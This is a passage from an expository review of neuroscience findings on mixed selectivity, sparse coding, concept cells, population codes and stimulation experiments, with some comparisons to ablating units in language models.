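Second, a 65% threshold is low when guessing gives 50%. The readout a + b, which gets XOR wrong only in (1,1), would be right 75% of the time if the neurons had little noise. XOR would then count as decodable even though no neuron mixes a and b. A score near 1 therefore shows that a linear readout can at least partly recover almost any grouping of the conditions, but it does not prove that the region mixes variables nonlinearly.

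Other recordings provide more direct evidence of nonlinear mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared two cortical areas in monkeys doing a working memory task. Neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity were more common in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than in the posterior parietal cortex, because more prefrontal neurons became selective during a trial.

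### Categories in orbitofrontal cortex

The best evidence for categories outside the sensory areas comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in choices based on value. Onken and colleagues analyzed 1,008 neurons from two monkeys that chose between different amounts of two juices, A and B. They described each neuron by its average response to nine or ten types of trial and clustered these responses without first deciding what the neurons might encode. They then compared the clusters with ten candidate variables.

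When Onken and colleagues allowed four variables, the clusters best matched the value of the offer of juice A, the value of the offer of juice B, the value of the chosen juice and which juice the monkey chose, the same four that earlier studies had found. The match was best overall with only two variables, the value of A when chosen and the value of B when chosen. Onken and colleagues think their measure may favor too few clusters, partly because the four variables are correlated in this task. The evidence that groups exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular list of them.

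They checked the result with a test called PAIRS, which David Raposo and colleagues had introduced in a 2014 study of rats, *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*. The test treats each neuron's response as an arrow and measures its angle to the arrows of its nearest neighbors. If neurons form groups, these angles are smaller than in random data. The PAIRS index is

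(θᵣₐₙ𝒹ₒₘ − θ𝒹ₐₜₐ) / θᵣₐₙ𝒹ₒₘ

where each θ is a typical angle. The index for the orbitofrontal neurons was 0.67, so their typical angle was only a third of the random one. Raposo and colleagues had used the same test on the rat posterior parietal cortex and found no categories.

The random data in PAIRS are a less strict comparison than the artificial populations that Posani and colleagues used. Onken and colleagues generated the data from Gaussian random numbers and do not mention matching the covariance of the real responses. If most responses vary along a few directions, as they would in a task with correlated variables, neighboring arrows can point the same way without forming groups. An index of 0.67 might therefore overstate how categorical the population is.

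This objection applies less easily to a 2019 study of the rat orbitofrontal cortex by Junya Hirokawa and colleagues, *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. As Onken and colleagues describe it, the study measured responses in 42 conditions, reduced them to 21 dimensions and found nine clusters, a number chosen because it was stable when the analysis was repeated on resampled data. Posani and colleagues based their artificial populations on those in the rat study, so the choice of comparison data is unlikely to explain why the rat study found categories and most of the mouse regions had none.

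The mouse study also provides little evidence about the orbitofrontal cortex. Only one part of it, the ventrolateral orbital area, had enough neurons for the main clustering test. That area did not pass, but the mice were locating a stimulus, not weighing different rewards, so both results could be correct.

If neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex do fall into categories, an experimenter might be able to target one function by targeting one category. The natural target would still be a group of neurons with similar responses, since no single neuron in the group carries the signal alone.

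### Interactions in the amygdala

The amygdala lies below the cortex, but it is a useful comparison because researchers have often described its neurons as responding specifically to faces, eyes or rewards. Putnam and Gothard (2019), in *Multidimensional Neural Selectivity in the Primate Amygdala*, tested whether these responses come from separate neurons. Two monkeys watched pairs of videos showing either unfamiliar monkeys or objects. Each monkey or object in the videos was paired with a fixed reward of zero, three or eight drops of juice, and the viewers learned to choose the one with the larger reward.

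Of 308 neurons, 255 responded to at least one of four things: events in the task, the category of the stimulus (monkey or object), its identity, or faces and eyes. Two thirds of these, 170 neurons, responded to more than one. Twelve responded to all four. Both this number and the number that responded to none were higher than would be expected by chance if the four kinds of selectivity were independent. This could happen if some neurons give clearer signals than others and so pass every statistical test more easily.

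Nonlinear mixing was less common. Putnam and Gothard tested each neuron for effects of category, reward and their interaction. They call a neuron mixed only if it had an interaction without a separate effect of either variable, and 11 neurons (3.6%) met this criterion. Another 51 had an interaction along with at least one separate effect. All 62 have nonlinear mixed selectivity under the definition given earlier, which counts any interaction, and they make up 20% of the population. The 3.6% figure is therefore not directly comparable with figures from studies that use the broader definition.

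Even the 20% depends on how we describe the stimuli. Only one monkey in each session earned three drops of juice. A neuron that fired only for this monkey would show an interaction between category and reward, which Putnam and Gothard use to define selectivity for identity. The neuron would have nonlinear mixed selectivity if we describe the stimuli by category and reward, but pure selectivity if we describe them by identity. We cannot tell from the experiment whether it combines two variables or responds to an individual's identity.

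### Why the studies disagree

Simple tasks can make neurons look either more or less specialized than they are. Putnam and Gothard argue that they make neurons look more specialized. If an experiment varies only faces, a neuron that also responds to rewards will look like a face cell. In their own richer task, only about 15% of neurons were selective for faces or eyes, and most of the selective neurons responded to several things.

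Posani and colleagues worry about the opposite error. Their mice had practiced one fairly simple task, often continuing after they had learned it, and such a task may not require separate groups of neurons. The paper cites Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022), who found that artificial recurrent networks needed distinct groups of units for complex tasks but not for simple ones. Recordings from animals that switch between several tasks might therefore reveal categories that the wheel task did not.

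These two concerns are compatible because they are about different properties. A richer task gives each neuron more chances to respond to a second variable, so it can only increase the number of neurons known to be mixed. It can also reveal that the mixed neurons fall into groups, if different tasks rely on different combinations of variables.

The choice of variables can hide groups of neurons for a similar reason. Onken and colleagues discuss a study by Blanchard and colleagues that found no categories of neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex. The monkeys chose between two gambles of different colors, only one of which revealed its outcome early. Blanchard and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron responded to the size of the stakes and to whether the gamble was informative, and the neurons did not cluster around either variable. But separate groups of neurons might have encoded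 the value of each color's gamble. Choosing two variables is like projecting a cloud of points onto a plane, where groups that are separate in the full space can overlap.

Clustering neurons without first choosing candidate variables avoids only part of this problem, because it can only group neurons by how they respond to what differs between trials. The wheel task varied the side and contrast of the stimulus but not, for example, the identity of an object or the kind of reward, so it could not reveal groups that differ only in how they respond to things it didn't vary.

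Researchers also differ in which cells they record. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, a senior author of the mouse study, thinks that many reports of specialized cells come from experiments with a single electrode, which can miss quieter neurons nearby that respond to a range of stimuli. Newer probes record many neurons at once, which reduces this bias but does not remove it, because researchers still choose which neurons to analyze. Posani and colleagues excluded neurons that fired less than once every two seconds on average and those that their model predicted poorly. Onken and colleagues kept only responses that differed strongly between types of trial.

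Sampling could explain why some studies overestimate the share of specialists, but it does not explain why neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex form clusters. Missing the quiet cells would leave fewer unclustered neurons in the sample without necessarily creating clusters among the rest. Real differences between regions are at least as plausible an explanation. PAIRS detected categories in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex and none in the rat parietal cortex, though the species, tasks and number of neurons also differed. Recording from both regions in the same animals during the same tasks would be a much better test.

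## Sparse coding and highly selective neurons

Some neurons in the human brain barely fire until a person sees or thinks of one particular actress or building. These neurons are the most favorable evidence for treating single neurons as meaningful, and the theory behind them is decades older than the recordings of them.

In 1972, the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception in five statements he called dogmas, reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. According to the second, sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. According to the fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. David Marr, who studied vision computationally, objected that describing what cells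 do leaves out the problem their activity solves.

Barlow's doctrine, which compares neurons to words, is less extreme than a code with one cell for each thing, because describing a scene takes several words and each word is useful in many scenes. The cells in a one-cell-per-thing code are called grandmother cells, a term that comes from a story Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT. Even in that story, a neurosurgeon has to remove several thousand cells to erase a patient's concept of his mother.

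*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) places these codes on a scale according to *a*, the fraction of the things a brain can represent that a given neuron responds to. If a brain can represent *U* things, a grandmother cell, which responds to only one of them, has *a* = 1/*U*. A neuron in a fully distributed, or dense, code has *a* = ½, and sparse codes lie in between.

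Denser codes can represent more things but are worse at representing several at once. Suppose 20 neurons are each on or off. With one neuron per thing, they can represent 20 things. If each thing activates three neurons, there are 1,140 possible patterns, and if each activates ten, there are 184,756. When two things appear together, two patterns of three neurons activate at most six neurons, and only 20 of the 1,140 patterns fit inside those six. Two patterns of ten typically activate about 15 neurons, and 3,003 patterns fit inside those.

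### Two measures of sparseness

Lifetime sparseness describes how few stimuli a given cell responds to, and population sparseness describes how few cells respond to a given stimulus. A population can be sparse in one sense but not the other. For example, if 100 cells are shown 100 pictures and every cell responds only to the first, each cell is highly selective, but that picture activates the whole population. If one cell responds to every picture and the others never respond, each picture activates only 1% of the cells, but the active cell is not selective.

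For graded responses, researchers often use an index that runs from 0 for a dense code to 1 for a sparse one. In the form that *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* gives, it is

S = (1 − A) / (1 − 1/n), where A = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

The r's are one cell's responses to n stimuli for lifetime sparseness, and n cells' responses to one stimulus for population sparseness.

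This index can give a highly selective cell a low score. A cell that fires once for each of 99 pictures and ten times for the hundredth scores only 0.41. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, raise this kind of objection and instead count the stimuli that drive a cell above a threshold.

Counting only the neurons that respond strongly ignores weaker responses that may carry information. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, imaged about 1,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of each of two monkeys while showing them 2,250 natural images. In the first monkey, an image drove an average of 0.49% of the cells above half of their peak response. A decoder that used all the responses had 54% accuracy at picking the right image out of the 2,250. Its accuracy was 28% with only the strongest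 0.5% of responses to each image, and it needed the strongest 40% to get close to 54%.

The average cell in this monkey also responded strongly to 0.49% of the images. The two averages have to agree when both measures use the same threshold, because they count the same strong responses, once by image and once by cell. Tang and colleagues take the match as a sign that the two kinds of sparseness go together, but only the low percentage is informative.

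### Learning a sparse code from natural images

Many cells in V1, called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at one place, one orientation and one scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether a preference for sparseness could account for this. They described a small patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ:

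I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ

Each pattern is a direction in the space of pixel values, and each coefficient aᵢ acts as the activity of one unit. The model chooses both to minimize

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty on activity. σ is a scaling constant, and λ sets how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy. One penalty they tried was S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, two units with activity 1 each have a total penalty of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A single unit with activity 1.41 has the same total squared activity but a penalty of only log 3, or about 1.10, so this function favors concentrating activity in fewer units.

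For each patch, the model finds the best coefficients for its current patterns. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the error over many patches. Olshausen and Field also rescaled the patterns to keep the coefficients' variances equal. Without this step, training could lower the penalty by making the patterns larger and the coefficients smaller.

Training started with 192 random patterns and used patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the patterns were localized, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, like simple cells. The resemblance was good but not exact, since the average pattern was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

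Sparse coding probably learns patterns that resemble the receptive fields of V1 cells because natural images are full of edges, and a code whose patterns look like short edges can describe those images with few active units. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular patterns that capture the most variance. These patterns spread across the whole image patch, and most look nothing like V1 receptive fields, because the method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which do not capture lines and edges.

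The penalty can also create a privileged basis, in which individual units have a special status, whereas reconstruction alone would not. If we rotated the coefficients and made the matching change to the patterns, the reconstruction would stay the same, but the activity would usually spread over more units and increase the penalty.

Sparse coding can use more patterns than the input has dimensions, a case Olshausen and Field (1997) explored in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. The patterns must then overlap, as features do in superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find directions in language models, rely on the same trade-off between accurate reconstruction and low activity.

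The 1996 result shows that a preference for sparseness is enough to produce units like simple cells, but not that the brain has such a preference. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, recorded responses to natural movies in ferrets of different ages and in rats that were awake or anesthetized. The changes in sparseness they measured contradicted the predictions of a sparse coding model.

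Many visual neurons are not sparse. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from neurons in monkey V1 and a later visual area, V4, and used models of individual neurons to predict their responses to 1.2 million images. The neurons ranged continuously from very sparse to not sparse. Many of the less sparse neurons fired steadily at rest, and one feature raised each neuron's activity while another lowered it. Silencing such a neuron would change the population's activity on most images.

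### Concept cells

The best-known selective neurons are in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons there in eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures.

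In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures triggered a response in any cell. Later, usually the same day, they showed the patient three to eight different views of the person or thing in each of those pictures. They counted activity as a response only if it exceeded the cell's baseline by at least five standard deviations.

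"Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain" reports recordings from 993 units, about a third of them single neurons and the rest small groups of neurons whose signals the electrode could not separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures shown. One unit in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston alone and barely or not at all for the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt.

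In another patient, a unit responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to pictures of someone else as Catwoman. A face and a string of letters share no obvious visual features, so the response probably depended on what the patient knew. A recording from a small group of neurons supports this interpretation. The neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house.

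Quian Quiroga and colleagues called a unit invariant if its activity distinguished the pictures of one person or thing from all the others better than it distinguished any of 99 random sets of pictures. Fifty-one units met this criterion, although eight of them responded to two different people or things. The most striking examples, which responded to both a person or thing and the written name, were eight of the 993 units, or less than 1%.

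### How many cells respond to one concept

Finding one Aniston cell implies that there are many. The medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons. If only one neuron represented each person or thing, the chance that any of the 993 recorded units would match any of the 94 pictures would be about 993 × 94 / 10⁹, or one in 10,000, but the researchers found more than a hundred responsive units.

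Each cell probably also responds to many things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that they could show only a tiny fraction of what a person might recognize. If a cell responded to only one subject among many thousands, they would rarely have found that subject in a half-hour session.

Waydo and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate a from 1,425 units in 34 sessions. For every possible value of a, they calculated how likely it was to produce the responses in each session, then used Bayes' rule to get a probability distribution for a. The mean was 0.54%, or 1.2% with a less strict definition of a response. At 0.54%, a typical picture activates about 5 million of the billion neurons. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them.

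They consider their estimate of *a* to be an upper bound, since electrodes miss silent neurons and the pictures showed things the patients knew well. The conversion to 50 to 150 objects assumes that the cells identify objects. If the cells instead track a few hundred things a person has recently encountered, each cell might respond to only one or a few of these, but a typical picture would still activate millions of cells.

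It is also probably wrong to assume that all cells are equally sparse. At a = 0.54%, an average session should have had 15.9 responsive units, but it had 7.9. Magyar and Collins found that a model with one level of sparseness fitted a later set of recordings very badly. Their best model of the hippocampus divides cells into two groups, with about 7% responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responding to only 0.1%. For a session of the same size, these figures predict about six responsive units, closer to what Waydo and colleagues observed. The two-group model fitted other parts of the medial temporal lobe less well.

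By this account, the small group produces about two thirds of all responses, so the cells researchers notice are not typical. If a person can recognize 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a cell in the small group would respond to at least 260 of them, and a cell in the large group to 10 to 30.

### What concept cells encode

Concept cells can become active when a person tries to recall a concept, without seeing its picture or name. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 86 units that responded to one picture and to the matching written name. The patients then learned a story built from these pictures and recalled it. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared as feedback, while the patient was trying to remember that item. The cells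 already had these preferences before the patients learned the story.

Whether a concept cell fires can also depend on the task. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, asked patients to compare pictures. Of 61 concept neurons, 33 also responded to pictures of other things, after a delay, but only when the patient had to compare them with the neuron's preferred concept. A simple interpretation is that the neurons fire when the person is thinking about the concept, whatever is on the screen.

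Concept cells that respond to more than one thing often respond to related things. A day after the first recording, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg.

The population as a whole shows a similar structure. Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded 4,917 units while patients viewed pictures from ten categories (*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, 2019). Classifiers trained on the neural activity for some members of a category could recognize new members. This would be impossible if every cell responded to an arbitrary set of things, because the activity for familiar members would not help identify a new one.

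In *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) suggest that highly selective cells may be a rare by-product of mixed selectivity. If the mixture of inputs varies continuously from cell to cell, a few cells will happen to respond to only one thing. Like Putnam and Gothard, they also suspect that some apparently selective cells are mixed cells that experimenters have not tested enough. The responses to Kudrow and Goldberg fit this second suggestion. The by-product account could explain why highly selective cells exist, but a cell that responds to both a face and a name still needs inputs that link the two.

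Concept cells may be unusual even within the brain. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) contrast them with the more distributed representations of knowledge in the neocortex. Posani and colleagues found few categories of neurons in the mouse neocortex.

### What sparseness means for editing

Silencing one neuron with a = 0.54% would change nothing for more than 99% of the things a person might see, because the neuron would have been silent anyway. If we silenced it only while the person was looking at Jennifer Aniston, the side effects would be even smaller, since few other concepts are active at that moment. Silencing it permanently would eventually affect all of the 50 to 150 things it responds to.

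The main problem is that the edit would barely affect the representation of Aniston either. If a readout gives equal weight to 5 million cells, losing one lowers its output by one part in 5 million. The remaining cells may also activate one another. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes the cells for a concept as an assembly in which a picture or a name activates some members, which then activate the rest.

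Silencing all 5 million cells would be far more effective, and sparseness would limit the damage to other concepts. If the brain assigned cells to concepts at random, each other concept would lose an average of 0.54% of its cells, or about 1.8% with the two groups that Magyar and Collins found. In a dense code with a = ½, each would lose half. Related concepts would lose more than these averages because their cells overlap, as those for Aniston and Kudrow do.

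The effect of deleting one unit therefore depends on how many others contribute to the same output, and language models have far fewer units than the medial temporal lobe. If the 10,240 hidden units in a layer of Gemma 3 4B were as sparsely active as Waydo and colleagues estimate neurons to be, about 55 would be active on a typical token. Deleting each one would remove about 2% of the output of a readout that weighted them equally.

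## Population codes and experiments that stimulate or silence neurons

A real readout might rely heavily on some neurons and ignore others, and recordings alone can't show which. Recordings show that a neuron's activity varies with a stimulus or a movement, but an edit works only if something downstream uses that activity. To test whether it does, experimenters have to change the activity and see how the animal's behavior changes.

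### The population vector

In a population code, many neurons together identify a variable that none of them identifies alone. The standard example comes from the motor cortex. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, recorded 282 neurons while monkeys reached from a central button to one of eight buttons around it. The firing rates of 224 neurons fitted the formula

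d = b + k cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction, b is the neuron's average rate over all directions, and k is the strength of its tuning. One neuron had b and k both close to 17. It fired at about 35 spikes per second for movements in its preferred direction and still at about 30 for movements 45 degrees away. None of the neurons responded to only one or two neighboring directions.

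One neuron's firing rate is therefore consistent with many possible movements, but the population can distinguish them. Each neuron contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, scaled by d − b, so the arrow points backward if the neuron fires below its average. The sum of the arrows is the population vector.

Suppose four neurons have preferred directions in a plane, with b = 20 and k = 10, and the arm moves at an angle of 30°.

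| Preferred direction | Rate | d − b | Contribution (x, y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 28.66 | 8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 90° | 25 | 5 | (0, 5) |
| 180° | 11.34 | −8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 270° | 15 | −5 | (0, 5) |

The contributions add up to (17.32, 10), which points at exactly 30°. Without the first neuron, the sum is (8.66, 10), which points at 49°. With 100 evenly spaced neurons instead of four, leaving one out turns the vector by at most 0.6°.

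Silencing a neuron distorts the vector more than leaving it out of the sum. If the first neuron's rate drops to 0 and the readout still subtracts 20, the neuron contributes (−20, 0), and the vector points at 139°. Even with 100 neurons, silencing one can turn the vector by about 2.6°. Leaving a neuron out is equivalent to fixing its rate at b, so it corresponds to mean ablation, while silencing corresponds to zeroing a unit.

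Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, repeated the analysis with 475 neurons. The population vector missed the true direction by 14.6° on average. Its direction became more stable as they drew larger random samples of neurons, but the improvement leveled off at about 150 neurons. They concluded that the code is relatively immune to cell loss.

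However, random samples can hide large differences between neurons. According to *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015), a small, highly informative subset can carry nearly all the information about a stimulus in a recorded population. Losing that subset could then do a lot of harm, even though losing random cells would do little. Neither result shows which cells the brain uses. An accurate population vector shows that the spinal cord could compute a movement's direction from these neurons, but not that it does so by adding vectors.

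### Activity that leaves the output unchanged

The three-dimensional population vector consists of three weighted sums of 224 firing rates. Changes in the rates can therefore cancel out in all three sums along 221 independent dimensions, which are the output-null dimensions of the readout.

The smallest example has two neurons and a muscle whose force is r₁ + r₂. If the rates change from (10, 10) to (15, 5), the force stays at 20, so the change is output-null. If they instead change to (15, 15), the force rises to 30. Whether a change is output-null depends on the pattern of activity across both neurons. The first neuron's rate rises from 10 to 15 in both cases, so we could not determine from a recording of that neuron alone whether the force will change.

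In 2014, Matthew Kaufman and colleagues used this idea to explain how monkeys can prepare a reach without starting it. Neurons in the motor and premotor cortex change their activity while a monkey waits for the signal to move, and both areas project to the spinal cord, yet the arm muscles stay quiet. Kaufman and colleagues proposed that this preparatory activity stays in output-null dimensions until the movement begins. The usual explanation had been that preparatory activity is a weaker version of the movement activity that stays below some threshold.

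If they are right, an experimenter could decode the planned reach from a direction in the activity and find that pushing the activity along that direction causes no immediate movement. The push might still affect movement later. The review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes output-null activity as essential to the overall computation, though it does not directly drive movement. In the example above, r₁ − r₂ could influence other neurons that change r₁ + r₂ a moment later.

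The evidence for this account is mixed. Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, argues that the account appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a frontal area that helps monkeys follow moving objects with their eyes. Preparatory changes in firing rate there predicted the later eye movement, which should not happen if those changes were confined to null dimensions. They propose that the area's output adjusts how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, rather than commanding a movement. Activity could then build up during preparation without moving the eyes, because there is no visual motion to respond to yet.

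Researchers cannot look up the brain's readout weights, so they also have to estimate which dimensions are null. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, a study of mice that lick to report a stimulus, defined movement dimensions as those in which a region's activity best matches activity in the nuclei that drive licking. This match is a correlation, so it does not establish that the nuclei read out those dimensions.

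### Learning with a known readout

A brain-computer interface avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the readout. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) let two monkeys move a cursor with the activity of 85 to 91 units in the motor cortex, where a unit is the spikes picked up by one electrode. At the start of each day, the researchers found the ten dimensions that best captured how the units varied together, which they call the intrinsic manifold. One mapping converted the units' activity into values along these dimensions, called factors, and a second converted the factors into the cursor's velocity.

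Once a monkey was moving the cursor well, the researchers scrambled either the mapping from units to factors or the mapping from factors to the cursor. When they scrambled the mapping from factors to the cursor, the monkey could regain control by using its existing activity patterns for different targets. After they scrambled the mapping from units to factors, good control required patterns that the units did not normally produce.

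For example, suppose two units' rates always rise and fall together, and the cursor's speed depends on r₁ + r₂. If the experimenter changes this to −(r₁ + r₂), the monkey can adapt by raising the rates where it used to lower them. If the speed instead depends on r₁ − r₂, the cursor won't move until the monkey learns to change one rate without the other.

The monkeys regained good control when the new mapping stayed within the manifold (42 sessions) but learned little when it did not (54 sessions). After the within-manifold sessions, their performance dropped briefly when the original mapping returned, a sign of learning. It did not drop after the other sessions. Sadtler and colleagues made sure that both kinds of new mapping were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes in the tuning of individual units. For one monkey, they also matched the number of possible mappings.

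These results apply to a few hundred trials over a few hours. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that several days of practice might let the animals learn new patterns. They also conclude that patterns across the population may be better candidates than individual neurons for the basic units of voluntary control. But the study tested only what animals can produce by themselves. An electrode or a laser can force neurons into combinations that the circuit would never generate, and the study does not show how the rest of the brain would respond to them.

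### Stimulating and destroying neurons in area MT

The best-known evidence that selective neurons affect perception comes from the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons prefer a particular direction of motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments in which monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest moving at random. The monkeys reported which of two opposite directions they saw by looking at one of two lights.

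Single neurons carried a lot of information about the direction of motion. Newsome and colleagues calculated how well an observer could do the task if it compared the responses of one recorded neuron with those of a hypothetical neuron that was identical but preferred the opposite direction. To be right 82% of the time, one such observer needed 4.4% of the dots to move together, while the monkey needed 6.1%. For 76% of the 60 neurons, the neuron's threshold on this measure was within a factor of two of the monkey's. But a neuron can carry enough information for a task even if the animal barely relies on that neuron.

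Destroying part of MT showed that the monkeys relied on the area. A toxin that killed 2 to 3 square millimeters of cortex raised the percentage of dots a monkey needed by a factor of 3 to 8. The damage affected only the opposite side of the visual field, and the monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes there as well as before. But its motion perception recovered within a week with daily practice. A monkey that lost all of MT in one hemisphere had a permanent deficit, though it was smaller than in the first week. Other pathways can evidently compensate in part, so a lasting edit may have less effect once the brain has adapted.

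Salzman, Britten and Newsome first published the stimulation experiments in 1990. While a monkey watched the dots, they passed a weak current through an electrode to make nearby neurons fire. Neurons in MT with the same preferred direction lie together in columns, and the current activated mainly cells within about 85 micrometers of the electrode's tip. Stimulation had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of those 30 sites, it made the monkey choose the neurons' preferred direction more often.

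Newsome and colleagues expressed the effect of stimulation as the percentage of extra dots that would have changed the monkey's choices by the same amount. This was 7.7% in one experiment and 20.1% in another, both larger than the 6.1% that the monkey in the earlier example needed to do the task. In one case, stimulation at two sites 250 micrometers apart biased the choices in opposite directions.

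The columns make this experiment possible. The electrode raises the activity of many neurons that favor the same choice, though it cannot select individual cells, so the stimulation is a rough version of steering along a direction. If cells with opposite preferences were mixed around the electrode's tip, their effects on the choice would tend to cancel, however selective each cell was.

### Equally selective sites with different effects

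The 1990 experiments did not explain why stimulation had no significant effect at half of the sites. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, found a partial explanation in the neurons' mixed selectivity. Most MT neurons also respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. Although depth was irrelevant to the task, they measured each site's disparity tuning before stimulating it.

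In two of the three monkeys, stimulation had much less effect at sites with strong disparity tuning (correlations of −0.69 and −0.52). Its effect was equivalent to 38.7% of the dots at one weakly tuned site and was not significant at one strongly tuned site. When one of these monkeys later judged depth instead of direction, stimulation had larger effects at the strongly tuned sites.

The sites where stimulation had little effect probably carried good information about direction too. DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated only where direction tuning was strong, and in 571 other recordings they found no relationship between how strongly a site was tuned to direction and how strongly it was tuned to disparity. The two monkeys seem to have relied less on neurons that also responded to depth, perhaps because this kept them from mistaking a change in depth for a change in direction.

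In the third monkey, the effect of stimulation was unrelated to disparity tuning (a correlation of −0.025), so this monkey apparently used both kinds of site. It also needed only 16.1% of the dots to move together, compared with 21.5% and 22.8% for the others, as we would expect if it combined signals from more neurons. Three animals are too few to be confident in that explanation. Still, sites with similar tuning in the same area affected behavior differently in different animals, which recordings of tuning alone could not have predicted.

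When stimulating a disparity-tuned site worked, the effect tended to be stronger if the dots appeared at the site's preferred depth. Depth therefore affected how well the stimulation worked, even though the task did not involve depth.

### From groups of cells to single cells

Optical methods let experimenters choose neurons by their responses instead of their location. They give neurons a light-sensitive protein, then use a focused laser to make selected ones fire. *All-optical interrogation of neural circuits in behaving mice* (2022) describes an example in which experimenters image the cortex while moving one of the mouse's whiskers to see how each neuron responds, then stimulate groups of 50 neurons.

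*How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020) found that mice could detect the activation of even smaller groups, of about 14 cortical neurons firing about 10 spikes each. An earlier experiment with less precisely targeted light put the threshold at about 60 neurons and 300 spikes in total. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because the newer method drove twice as many spikes in each neuron and activated cells that were closer together.

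Detection is an easier test than the one in MT. The mouse only has to report that something happened, and with training it can learn to respond to whatever the stimulation feels like. Fourteen neurons might therefore be enough to make a mouse notice a change, but not to make it perceive a particular thing or choose one action over another.

When only one neuron is stimulated, even detecting the stimulation is barely possible. In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to lick when they felt weak electrical pulses in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. Then, on some trials, the experimenters stimulated only one cell. This induced a response in 5% of trials on average, with long and variable reaction times. Excitatory neurons had weak effects, while inhibitory neurons had stronger but less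 consistent ones.

Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron can improve a rat's detection of a touch. They infer that the readout gives disproportionate weight to inhibitory interneurons and to deep-layer neurons that respond strongly to the whiskers. Selectivity partly predicts a neuron's effect here, since the more responsive excitatory cells had more influence. But cell type and depth also matter, and the effect of any one cell falls far short of controlling the animal's report.

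A single neuron can have little influence even where a signal passes through relatively few cells. Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single neurons in the part of the thalamus that relays touch signals from the whiskers to the cortex. This part has relatively few neurons, but the animals responded no more often when the researchers stimulated one of them than when they stimulated none. The researchers conclude that the thalamus represents touch in a more distributed way than other parts of the whisker system.

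### Circuits in which one cell is enough

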